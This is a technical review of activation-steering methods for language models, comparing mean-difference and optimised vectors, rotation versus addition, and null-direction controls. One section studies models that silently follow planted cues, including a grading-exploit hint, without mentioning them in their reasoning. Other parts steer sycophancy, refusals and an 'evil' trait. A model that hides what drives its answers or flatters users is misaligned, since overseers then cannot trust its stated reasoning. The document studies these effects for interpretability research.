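*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes 32 BiPO vectors trained on two Llama models to vary how much the models sought a relationship with the user, for example through personal disclosures and displays of emotion. The researchers first tested strengths from −20 to 20, but perplexity and the probabilities of more and less relationship-seeking responses showed that only −2 to 2 was stable.

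This is less surprising given that BiPO trains its vectors at strength 1, so a strength of 20 is well outside the range used in training.

In the second round, a language model scored responses at nine strengths from −2 to 2. The researchers wanted a vector that made relationship-seeking rise steeply with strength while reducing coherence little. They weighted these two aims equally and chose a vector at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They then tested it on 12 benchmarks. At strengths between −1 and 1, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's, but strengths of ±1.5 harmed performance more.

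297 people rated conversations with the steered model. Their ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with strength, and coherence showed no significant trend. The main trials, with 3,534 participants, used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. People found the model most engaging at about 0.5, so expressing the behaviour more strongly did not always have a stronger effect on the user. An experiment with only two strengths could have missed this.

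Two results limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the chosen range. Sycophancy rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so changing the strength affected more than the intended trait, even where most benchmarks were stable. The researchers also showed that users could not easily get the steered model to drop its style, whereas prompted models did drop theirs. They ran this test at ±1.5, so it is weaker evidence about the milder strengths that participants encountered.

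### Steering the prompt or every token

Adding a vector at every token, including those the model generates, disturbs each step of the answer. An alternative is to add it only to prompt tokens. This changes the keys and values that the model stores for those tokens at later layers. Generated tokens use these keys and values in attention, so the vector can still influence the whole answer.

Bao and colleagues trained vectors to steer only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, learning the strength along with the direction. The table compares these vectors with ones that they trained with the same preference objective for use at every token. The arithmetic columns give the model's percentage of correct answers on a small version of GSM8K while it is steered towards unrelated concepts.

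| Model | AxBench, every token | AxBench, four prompt tokens | Arithmetic, unsteered | Arithmetic, every token | Arithmetic, four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.769 | 0.803 | 79.0 | 5.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.886 | 0.905 | 93.0 | 4.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.982 | 1.102 | 97.0 | 6.9 | 79.2 |

The prompt-only vectors steered at least as well as the other vectors on AxBench and preserved most of the arithmetic ability that the others destroyed. They still lowered accuracy by 18 to 29 points, more than asking for the concepts in the prompt did.

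Steering more prompt tokens did not always improve the overall score. In a smaller test on Qwen, steering the entire prompt gave the highest concept score, 1.58 out of 2, but an overall AxBench score of 0.88. Steering four tokens lowered the concept score to 1.33 but raised the overall score to 1.16.

Steering only a few tokens can fail when the prompt is long. On the arithmetic prompts, which averaged about 1,000 tokens, the prompt-only vectors had a steering score of 0.39 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.70 for steering every token. In Qwen, the prompt-only vectors scored higher, at 1.08 compared with 0.90. Steering every token was the most robust method when the user's prompt asked the model to avoid the concept.

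Bao and colleagues argue that ordinary vectors, including mean differences, can't simply be moved to prompt tokens, because the best direction differs between the two uses and the strength would need retuning. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, however, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied existing directions from the last prompt token for a short span, sometimes to that token alone. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that steering throughout the answer gave, with less loss of general ability. The two findings are compatible if existing directions work but aren't optimal, and Zhu and Zhu did vary the strength along with the span.

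They also show why changing one token can have the same effect as adding a prompt token. An attention head computes a weighted average of values. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token would have weight 3 and value 6. Changing the existing token's weight to 4 and its value to 5 gives the same weighted sum, 20, and the same total weight, 4, so the head's average is the same. A steering vector can make this change if it can adjust the token's key, which determines the weight, independently of its value.

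The match is exact only for certain queries, because both original weights depend on the query. For other queries, the error bound grows in proportion to their distance from these. The proof also covers only one layer, with the rest of the context held fixed, so it makes lasting effects plausible but does not show that steering and prompting work the same way throughout a model.

### Adding or rotating

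Addition changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate it instead. They choose a plane with two perpendicular axes of length 1. The first, b₁, is a mean-difference direction, and the second, b₂, comes from a principal component of the directions found at different layers. If p is the part of h that lies in this plane, then

h′ = h − p + |p|(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

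The researcher chooses the angle θ, and the component of h outside the plane stays the same. If h = (3, 4, 5) and the first two coordinates form the plane, then |p| = 5. Setting θ to 0 gives (5, 0, 5), and setting it to 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 5), both with the original length of 7.1. Adding 2 to h along b₁ instead gives (5, 4, 5), which has length 8.1.

Ignoring the change in length, adding αv to h rotates h towards v in the plane containing both. However large α is, h never turns past v, because addition leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged. The turn is therefore less than 180 degrees. Rotating h to a chosen angle has no such limit. The angle also has a natural range of 0 to 360 degrees, whereas α has no upper bound.

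Vu and Nguyen argue that direction matters more than length because current models normalise activations before each attention and MLP step. Length can still affect the result, because this normalisation doesn't rescale the residual stream itself, and the outputs that later layers add change the direction of a longer vector less.

Their own comparison of rotation and addition shows little difference in effect. They tuned both methods and used each to change whether six models refused requests. One automatic classifier gave the two methods identical scores in every model, while another gave scores within two percentage points of each other. Rotation was easier to tune because it needed only one angle, whereas addition needed a strength for each layer.

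They also report more stable text in their fixed plane than in the plane containing h and v. For Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity at the worst angle was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the other. Both conditions used rotation over a full circle, which includes angles addition can't reach, so the comparison is evidence about the choice of plane, not about whether rotation works better than addition. When every activation was rotated, two models with 3 billion parameters often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Rotating only activations with a positive component along the direction reduced the problem.

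The formula preserves length exactly, although *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that Angular Steering does not when it projects activations onto the plane. Preserving length may not be the best aim. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of direction and length in seven models. Classifiers recognised concepts such as sentiment about as well after every activation was scaled to length 1, while length alone was nearly useless. Yet when they rotated activations strongly, to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, making the activations 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Extra length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the concept's effect.

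Addition lengthens an activation as well as turning it. Moving it from perpendicular to the steering vector to a cosine of 0.7 with that vector makes it 40% longer. Aparin and Gaintseva tested increases of only up to 20% in their scaling experiment, so the best length could be greater. Comparisons between the methods should therefore match the angle and report the length. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets its rotation methods by angle but varies addition by a raw coefficient from −10 to 10, so it is unclear which settings are equally strong.

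## Mean differences and optimised vectors on the same tasks

Some optimised vectors steer much better than mean differences on the AxBench benchmark, but the two kinds perform about equally well on a task about how openly models describe their reasoning. The results differ partly because of the tasks and partly because of how the researchers built and tuned the vectors.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of machine-written descriptions, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling".

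Each concept has 144 training texts. GPT-4o mini wrote half of them, working the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The other half are the Gemma model's answers to other instructions, without the concept. To test a vector, the researchers had the steered model answer 10 new instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to score the vector at that strength.

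GPT-4o mini also judged the answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f),

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. A good unsteered answer gets 0 for the concept and 2 for each of the others. Its ordinary mean would be 1.33, although no steering has taken place, while its harmonic mean is 0. A fluent text about the concept that ignores the question also scores 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. The instruction rating covers only the topic, so a wrong answer can still get full marks. This helps explain how the vectors that Bao and colleagues tested could score well on AxBench and still ruin the model's arithmetic.

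The paper also introduced ReFT-r1, an optimised vector trained both to detect a concept and to produce it. During training, the researchers take the dot product of the vector w with each token's activation, set negative values to zero, and average the k largest. They then add w times this average to every activation. If k is 3 and the largest values are 6, 5 and 4, they add 5w. Training raises the probability of the target responses and penalises dot products outside the top k. At test time, the researchers add αw, as with any other steering vector.

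These were the scores in January 2025:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Plain likelihood vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

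A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations by adding up a few vectors from a large learned list. Researchers call each vector a feature, and they can steer with it without collecting examples of the target concept.

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, but the worst method in the table was also an optimised vector. Its low score is probably weak evidence about the likelihood objective, because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings by how well each vector detected concepts, not by how well it steered. Later researchers trained a fixed vector with the likelihood objective, and it scored 0.504 and 0.633 at layer 20 of the two models, close to ReFT-r1.

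The mean difference was also at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones, in answer to different instructions. The average difference therefore reflects authorship and subject matter as well as the concept. A text with the concept still scored higher along the vector than a text without it about 94% of the time, the same as for ReFT-r1, but the vector was weak at steering. The judge may also have favoured ReFT-r1, because the judge model wrote the texts that ReFT-r1 learned to make more probable.

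### Better features from sparse autoencoders

The label of a sparse-autoencoder feature usually describes the texts that activate it, but strengthening a feature that responds to a topic does not necessarily make the model write about that topic. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "primary". Strengthening it had no useful effect until the model began repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

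They therefore select features by their effect on the output. They strengthen a feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the tokens that the feature's vector favours become more probable. In the 9B model, features that did well on this test scored 0.546 on AxBench at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, about three times the original figures.

Selection accounts for only part of this gain. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without selecting features, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Selection also removes the concepts whose features fail, while ReFT-r1's scores cover all 500 concepts. The result shows that some features steer well, but not that a researcher who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it.

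Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, steering with the best-matched features came close to the AxBench score of about 0.6 for LoRA fine-tuning, but prompting was still better. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on a sample of the original labels, so the tags were probably easier concepts. The researchers found that the judge had given a concept score of 0 to some answers that clearly matched the tag, so some of the scores may be too low.

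### Training a vector to imitate a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained vectors to imitate a prompt's effect, because prompting had beaten every steering vector in the original AxBench results. They ran the model twice on the same answer, once after a prompt that asks for the behaviour and once after one that doesn't. The difference between the two activations at a token is the prompt's effect there. This effect was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards the behaviour, and small at many other tokens, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount at every token.

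Their method learns a strength for each token from its activation:

h′ = h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine the strength. The researchers trained these either for likelihood or for imitation, which minimises the squared error between the steered and prompted activations at the steered layer and all later layers. If only the steered layer counted, the best fixed vector would be the mean of the activation differences, for the reason given earlier. Including the later layers makes an optimised vector different from that mean.

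The table gives AxBench scores for layer 20, where the mean difference scored 0.178 in the 2B model and 0.322 in the 9B model.

| Strength | Layers steered | Objective | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One | Likelihood | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Fixed | One | Imitation | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Learned per token | One | Likelihood | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| Learned per token | One | Imitation | 0.367 | 0.900 |
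| Learned per token | All | Imitation | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The version that steers all layers beat prompting in both models, though its answers in the 2B model were noticeably less relevant to the question. It has a separate direction and strength rule at every layer, so comparing it with a single vector isn't fair. Among the single-layer vectors, the best objective depended on the model. Imitation raised the fixed vector's score by 0.27 in the 9B model and lowered it by 0.19 in the 2B model. RePS, the preference objective described earlier, did well in both models, scoring 0.606 and 0.892 with a fixed vector.

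Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the methods on three personality traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They adjusted each vector's strength until the answers reached a given level of coherence, then measured how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. This prevents a method from scoring higher only because it degrades the text more. All the vectors below have a fixed strength and act at one layer.

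| Vector | Llama 3.2 3B, coherence 80 | Llama 3.2 3B, prompt's coherence | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence 80 | Llama 3.1 8B, prompt's coherence | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence 80 | Qwen2.5 7B, prompt's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 46.1 | 28.9 | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Likelihood | 72.5 | 42.9 | 88.4 | 44.0 | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Imitation | 79.3 | 57.4 | 89.0 | 50.1 | 71.6 | 48.8 |

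"Prompt's coherence" is the average coherence of answers to a prompt that asks for the trait, which is a stricter standard than a coherence of 80. The optimised vectors were clearly stronger in both Llama models. In Qwen, the mean difference was slightly stronger at a coherence of 80 but much weaker at the stricter standard. Here the steered model wrote both the positive and the negative answers to the same questions, so the mismatched texts in AxBench can't be the only reason that mean differences do worse.

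A mean-difference method did better than a fixed likelihood-trained vector at getting models to follow instructions about answer format, in all four models tested. Gemma 2 2B followed 39% of the instructions with the mean-difference method and 11% with the likelihood-trained vector, no better than without steering. But the mean-difference method set its strength separately for each input, while the likelihood-trained vector had a fixed strength (α = 1). A likelihood-trained vector with a learned strength at each token reached 55%.

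### Averaging the direction and learning the strength

A researcher can also combine the two approaches. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compute a direction d at each layer from labelled prompts and keep it fixed. They then train a rule that sets the strength for each token:

h′ = h + (c·h + b) d

Gradient descent adjusts only c and b to make the desired answers to a few example prompts more likely. The strength can be negative, so the method can steer one part of an answer towards a behaviour and another part away from it.

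The researchers tested it on 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step arithmetic and positive film reviews. With mean-difference directions, the average accuracy changed as follows:

| Strength | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| Learned | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 |

The directions are identical in each column, so the gain comes from the strength. Some of the gain may come from varying the strength between layers rather than adapting it to context, because the learned rule could do both while the fixed method used a single α for all layers. With directions from another kind of probe, learned strengths raised accuracy on arithmetic from 42% to 76%, averaged over the four models, but on film reviews only from 86.0% to 87.5%. A fixed strength seems to be enough for a uniform change of tone.

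Using directions from the same probe, Hsu and colleagues' method also beat LoRA and ReFT, which trains small changes to activations, in three of the four models. Their method had an advantage in this comparison because it used up to 200 labelled prompts per task to find its directions, in addition to the example answers that all the methods used.

When steering strengths are learned, success is weaker evidence about the direction, because the optimised strength rule can produce much of that success even when the direction is unrelated to the task. In Qwen, random directions with learned strengths reached 72% accuracy, compared with 65% for the probe's directions with a fixed strength.

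### Four ways to make a model mention a cue

The closest comparison between the two approaches is *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, July 2026), which concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted cue that pointed to a wrong option. The cue was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about how to exploit the grading, or a tip from an unethical insider. Models often pick the suggested option without mentioning the cue in their reasoning, and the researchers wanted a vector that would make the models mention it.

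They built the vector in four ways:

- Contrastive: the mean difference between the model's own reasoning that mentioned the cue and its reasoning that didn't.
- Synthetic: the mean difference between template texts that mention the cue and template texts that ignore it.
- Specific: a vector optimised to raise the probability of texts that mention this particular cue.
- Generic: a vector optimised to raise the probability of one fixed text, in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem.

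For each combination of model, dataset and cue, all four vectors had the same length and were applied at the same layer. The models were Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, and the questions came from three datasets: MMLU, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers tried the professor's opinion as a cue on all three datasets and the other three cues only on GPQA. A language-model judge decided whether the reasoning mentioned the cue.

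In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, each of the four vectors raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 0.24 to 0.28. With the same cue, the contrastive vector raised it by only 0.10 on BBH and 0.06 on GPQA. Steering had almost no effect in the smallest model on any dataset. In Qwen, it had almost no effect on MMLU and BBH, and its small effects on GPQA varied with the cue.

On MMLU, the contrastive vector raised the share of answers that picked the suggested option only from 0.32 to 0.35, so greater reliance on the cue probably doesn't explain why the model mentioned it more often. Among the answers that picked that option, the share that failed to mention the cue fell from 0.31 to 0.05. On GPQA, that share fell only from 0.39 to 0.37, so most of the small gain there came from answers that hadn't followed the cue. The MMLU result is therefore much better evidence of more honest reasoning.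 Accuracy on MMLU fell by 7 percentage points.

The contrastive vectors also worked outside their original settings. A vector's effect in a new setting depended mainly on how easy that setting was to steer. Across datasets, this effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the new dataset, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its original dataset. The 0.97 is inflated because both effects were calculated from the same unsteered answers. Measuring them on separate halves of the questions lowered the correlation to about 0.75. For transfer between cues, the same check lowered it from 0.87 to 0.41, so that result is less certain.

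The four vectors pointed in quite different directions. These are the cosines for the professor cue on GPQA:

| Vectors compared | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two mean differences | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| The two optimised vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| A mean difference and an optimised vector, largest absolute value | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Cosines of this size are about what random directions would give. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction, which fits the mathematical argument that vectors can differ in ways later layers ignore. But they measured the cosines on GPQA, while the large, nearly equal gains were on MMLU. The contrastive vector's gain of 0.06 on GPQA has a margin of error of 0.09, so a real difference between the methods there could easily go undetected. They also didn't steer with random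 vectors, which would show how much of the MMLU gain any vector of that length could produce.

Differences in layer also weaken the comparison between datasets. For each combination of model, dataset and cue, the researchers chose the layer where a probe best predicted whether the reasoning would mention the cue. They therefore applied Gemma-3 12B's vectors at layer 10 on MMLU, layer 3 on BBH and layer 15 on GPQA, which may explain part of the difference in effect. This doesn't affect the comparison between the four methods on the same dataset, although a different layer might have suited the optimised vectors better.

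### Costs and when to use each

Data are rarely the main expense. The 144 texts for an AxBench concept cost less than a cent, and both kinds of vector can use them. But a contrastive mean difference needs enough examples of both behaviours, which can be hard to get from the model itself. Qwen, for example, mentioned the metadata cue in only 41 of 283 training answers on GPQA. Templates avoid this problem, and so does optimisation, because the researcher supplies the target text.

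Computing a mean difference takes less memory than optimising a vector. But choosing its strength can take much longer than finding the direction, because the model has to generate a set of answers at every strength tested. In Qwen2.5 7B, the search for a fixed strength took Hsu and colleagues about an hour per task, while training the strength rule took under three minutes. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the search took nearly three hours and the training under four minutes.

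Neither approach reliably has fewer side effects. In AxBench, stronger steering made answers less relevant with every method, but answers steered with ReFT-r1 expressed the concept most strongly at any given level of relevance. When Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and tested them on all 11 tasks, the damage depended heavily on the target task. Methods with learned strengths were consistently among the less harmful, but for two tasks about refusing requests, fixed strengths did about as well.

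A mean difference is a good first choice when the model already shows the behaviour sometimes and the researcher can match the examples closely. Gemma-3 12B mentioned the cue in 62% of its MMLU answers before any steering, which may be why a simple average was enough. Optimisation has a clearer advantage when the model would almost never produce the desired text unprompted, as with most AxBench concepts, or when the text must stay highly coherent.

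The choice also depends on whether the direction must detect the behaviour as well as cause it. In Qwen2.5 7B, directions from labelled prompts detected the concepts in Hsu and colleagues' tasks with 96% accuracy on average across layers. Directions that ReFT trained only to produce the right answers reached 69%, barely above the 66% for random directions. ReFT-r1 avoids this weakness because its training includes detection.

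## Testing whether the effect is specific to the direction

To test whether a steering vector's effect is specific to its direction, researchers compare it with the effects of null directions, which lack the claimed content but share other properties with the vector, such as its length. The control is stricter when the null directions share more of these properties, because a difference in effect then has fewer alternative explanations. We therefore can't judge a claim of specificity without knowing which null directions were used.

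### No steering and sign reversal

The simplest control is to run the same model on the same inputs without the vector. This shows whether the model would have behaved the same way anyway, but not whether another vector would have worked just as well.

Sign reversal, which subtracts the vector instead of adding it, tests for general damage. If a vector merely disrupts the model, adding and subtracting it may move the score the same way. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They asked models to write long stories and had a language model pick out the main events in each. An event counted as "social" if it changed the relations between characters. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the activation at the end of one event, whether the next would be social. They then steered with the classifier's direction, measuring strength in standard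 deviations of the training activations along that direction.

In Gemma-4-31B, adding the vector at strength 8 lowered the average share of social events by 11.7 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.9 points. The text was breaking down, with 22 of 30 stories degenerate when the vector was added and 29 of 30 when it was subtracted. At strengths 16 and 32, every story in both directions was degenerate and contained no events, so its social share was counted as zero. Someone who tested only subtraction could have reported a large and successful reduction in social events.

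OLMo-3.1-32B passed the same test. With 100 stories per condition, adding the vector at strength 16 raised the social share by 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4 points.

The sign-reversal test is easy to pass when the added vector cv is small. Adding cv then changes the behaviour score s by about c·vᵀ∇s, where ∇s is the score's gradient, so replacing v with −v reverses the change even if v is random. Passing the test therefore rules out damage that pushes the score the same way regardless of sign, but many other directions might pass it too.

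### Random vectors of equal length

The most common null direction is a random vector with the same length as the steering vector. If every direction is equally likely, the random vector is called isotropic. This control tests whether adding any vector of that length would have the same effect. The language vector that Srivastav tested passed this test easily.

However, steering with a random vector can also change a model's output. In the OLMo experiment, Jung and colleagues also steered with one random direction, perpendicular to the classifier's. It lowered the social share by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 points at strength 32, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

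| Strength | Random vs unsteered | Added vs unsteered | Subtracted vs unsteered | Added vs random | Subtracted vs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.6 | −13.7 | +6.7 | −10.6 |
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | −24.4 | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | −32.7 | +33.9 | −24.9 |

Because the random vector lowered the score, comparing with it overstates the effect of adding the steering vector and understates the effect of subtracting it. At strength 8, adding the steering vector gave a clearly higher score than the random vector did, but not a clearly higher score than no steering, so a researcher needs both comparisons. Testing one random direction also doesn't show how much the effect varies between random directions, and another draw might have raised the score. At strengths 16 and 32, the steering effects are large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

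Sometimes the margin is much narrower. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for particular languages scored 65.9 on a multilingual set of school maths problems, while random vectors of equal length scored 62.4. The language vectors did better in 10 of the 12 languages. A second comparison in the paper, on whether one sentence follows from another, didn't control for length, because every random vector had a length of 1 instead of the language vector's length.

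Null directions also need the same tuning as the vector under test, because learned strengths can make even random directions effective. Hsu and colleagues' random directions gave modest gains on only three of the 11 tasks when the strength was fixed. When the strengths were learned, the random directions also partly succeeded at making film reviews positive, though they still failed on three other tasks.

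The main weakness of isotropic random vectors as a control is that they are nearly perpendicular to every direction of interest. Outperforming them therefore shows only that a steering vector works better than directions almost unrelated to it.

### Directions along which activations vary

A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. An isotropic random vector spreads its length evenly across all of them on average, so a large part of it may lie along directions that barely affect the model's output.

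Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added vectors of increasing length to the activations at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2. They recorded the KL divergence between the original and the new next-token predictions, averaged over about 2 million tokens. As a stricter null than isotropic vectors, they used the difference between two random activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These vectors changed the predictions more than isotropic vectors of equal length did. Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as these simulated differences.

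Compared with the stricter null directions, the small errors a sparse autoencoder makes when it rebuilds an activation did not have unusually large effects, although the result varied by layer. Other researchers had found that these errors changed the model's predictions far more than isotropic vectors of the same length, which had looked like a serious flaw in the autoencoders. The autoencoders' features all had larger effects than isotropic vectors, but only some had larger effects than the null directions.

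Lee and Heimersheim also warn against using a null direction that runs from the current activation h towards some other activation. Such a direction contains −h, so adding it partly erases what the model had computed. These vectors had larger effects than differences between two unrelated activations, so they are an unfair comparison for a steering vector without a −h component.

Luo and colleagues use a related control in *SteerCheck*, where they build vectors as randomly weighted sums of the top eight principal components of the activations. If the steering vector works better than these, then not just any direction in which the activations naturally vary a lot would have worked.

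A null direction can be constructed even more like a mean difference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) makes random-difference directions by pairing web texts at random and averaging 30 of the resulting activation differences. This is how a mean difference is usually computed, except that no concept separates the two sides.

Vectors built for other tasks are another strict control, because they carry meaningful content that is wrong for the task being tested. Shih and colleagues tested a past-tense vector in Qwen that beat a random vector of equal length but did not beat the vectors built for other tasks.

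### Shuffled labels

A label-shuffled vector comes from the same contrast pairs as the steering vector. For each pair, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which text counts as positive, and then averages the differences as usual. Swapping the labels of a pair only reverses the sign of its difference dᵢ, so the result is

w = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This is why such vectors are also called sign-randomised.

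A vector computed with shuffled labels uses the same texts, layer, token position and averaging as the real vector. If the real vector has a stronger effect than many of these shuffled-label vectors, its effect depends on the labels and not just on the texts and procedure.

The statistical test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the labels meant nothing, either text in a pair would be equally likely to be the positive one. Even when this holds, the test can't distinguish the target behaviour from anything else that differs in the same way in every pair. In the pairs that Luo and colleagues used to build a vector against sycophancy, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Shuffling the labels disrupts their link to "No" as well as their link to resisting flattery, so outperforming the shuffled vectors can't show which of the two the vector represents.

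### Why equal length isn't equal disturbance

The researcher also has to choose a strength for each of these null directions. It can match the steering vector's length or its off-target KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

We can work out how the two kinds of matching differ. Suppose steering changes the logit of token i by δᵢ. If its old probability was pᵢ, its new one is pᵢ exp(δᵢ) divided by the sum of pⱼ exp(δⱼ) over all tokens. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

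KL = log Σ pᵢ exp(δᵢ) − Σ pᵢδᵢ

When the δᵢ are small, the logarithm is approximately the mean of the δᵢ plus half their variance, both weighted by the probabilities pᵢ. The mean cancels against the second term, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ × variance of the δᵢ

Only the variance counts, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For a short steering vector cv, the logit changes are approximately cJv, where J is the logits' matrix of derivatives, as before. The variance is then proportional to c² and quadratic in v. Averaged over the unrelated prompts, the off-target KL is

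κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F is the average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, known as the Fisher information matrix. The number vᵀFv measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to v. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove the same formula for a single activation.

Now fix κ and solve for the strength, which gives c = √(2κ/vᵀFv). The effect on the behaviour score is about c·vᵀ∇s, so it becomes

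Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

Doubling v doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio measures the change in behaviour per unit of disturbance, regardless of v's length. If vectors are instead compared at equal length, one can score higher just because the model's predictions respond strongly to it on every kind of text.

Matching the null direction to the steering vector by KL instead of by length can reverse the result. Suppose ∇s = (3, 2) and F is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The steering vector (0.1, 0) changes the score by 0.3, and a null direction of the same length, (0, 0.1), changes it by 0.2, so the steering vector has the larger effect. But the steering vector's KL is 0.045, and the null direction's is only 0.005. Lengthening the null direction to (0, 0.3) raises its KL to 0.045 and its effect to 0.6, twice that of the steering vector.

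Differences of this size, and far larger ones, occur in real models. Wang and colleagues calculated F exactly in the smallest GPT-2 and found that its eigenvalues, which give the response along its main directions, fell by more than six orders of magnitude within a few hundred directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the activation towards different directions while keeping its length fixed, and the KL response differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions they tested. In the Gemma story experiment, the steering vector disturbed the model more than random vectors of equal length did. It made every story degenerate at the two highest strengths, while the random vectors produced no degenerate stories at any strength.

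Wang and colleagues also use F to find the vector that changes a concept by a given amount with the smallest KL. In tests on three kinds of verb inflection, for the same change in the verbs, the mean-difference vector typically caused 1.4 times as much off-target KL as their vector in GPT-2, 2.2 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much in Qwen3-8B.

Matching KL also has limits. The quadratic formula holds only for small changes, so a researcher has to search for the strength that gives the desired KL. The result depends on which unrelated prompts the researcher chooses and how many tokens they include. Two vectors with the same KL may still disturb quite different abilities.

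### SteerCheck

Luo and colleagues combined the controls in a test of one mean-difference vector, built to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and added at layer 28. The score was the difference between the logits of two answers, averaged over 128 questions. They drew 320 null directions from each of three families, 960 in all. For every vector, they used only neutral prompts to search for a strength that gave an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11. They set the passing criteria before seeing the results.

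Adding the steering vector raised the score by 4.23, and subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90. To pass the test, the vector needed a larger mean effect than each family, with a p-value below 0.01 after correction for three comparisons.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that matched or beat 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
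|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.01558 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The vector passed the test against the first two families and narrowly failed against the third, so testing it only against isotropic vectors would have shown a clear success.

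The vector also had to pass a second test, meant to catch vectors that help on average but make some answers much worse. The test used the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes, which was −1.50, so seven questions moved at least that far in the wrong direction. The vector failed against all three families. About 97% of the isotropic vectors did at least as well, presumably because their effects were generally smaller. Luo and colleagues don't know how sensitive this test is, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity and not as evidence against it.

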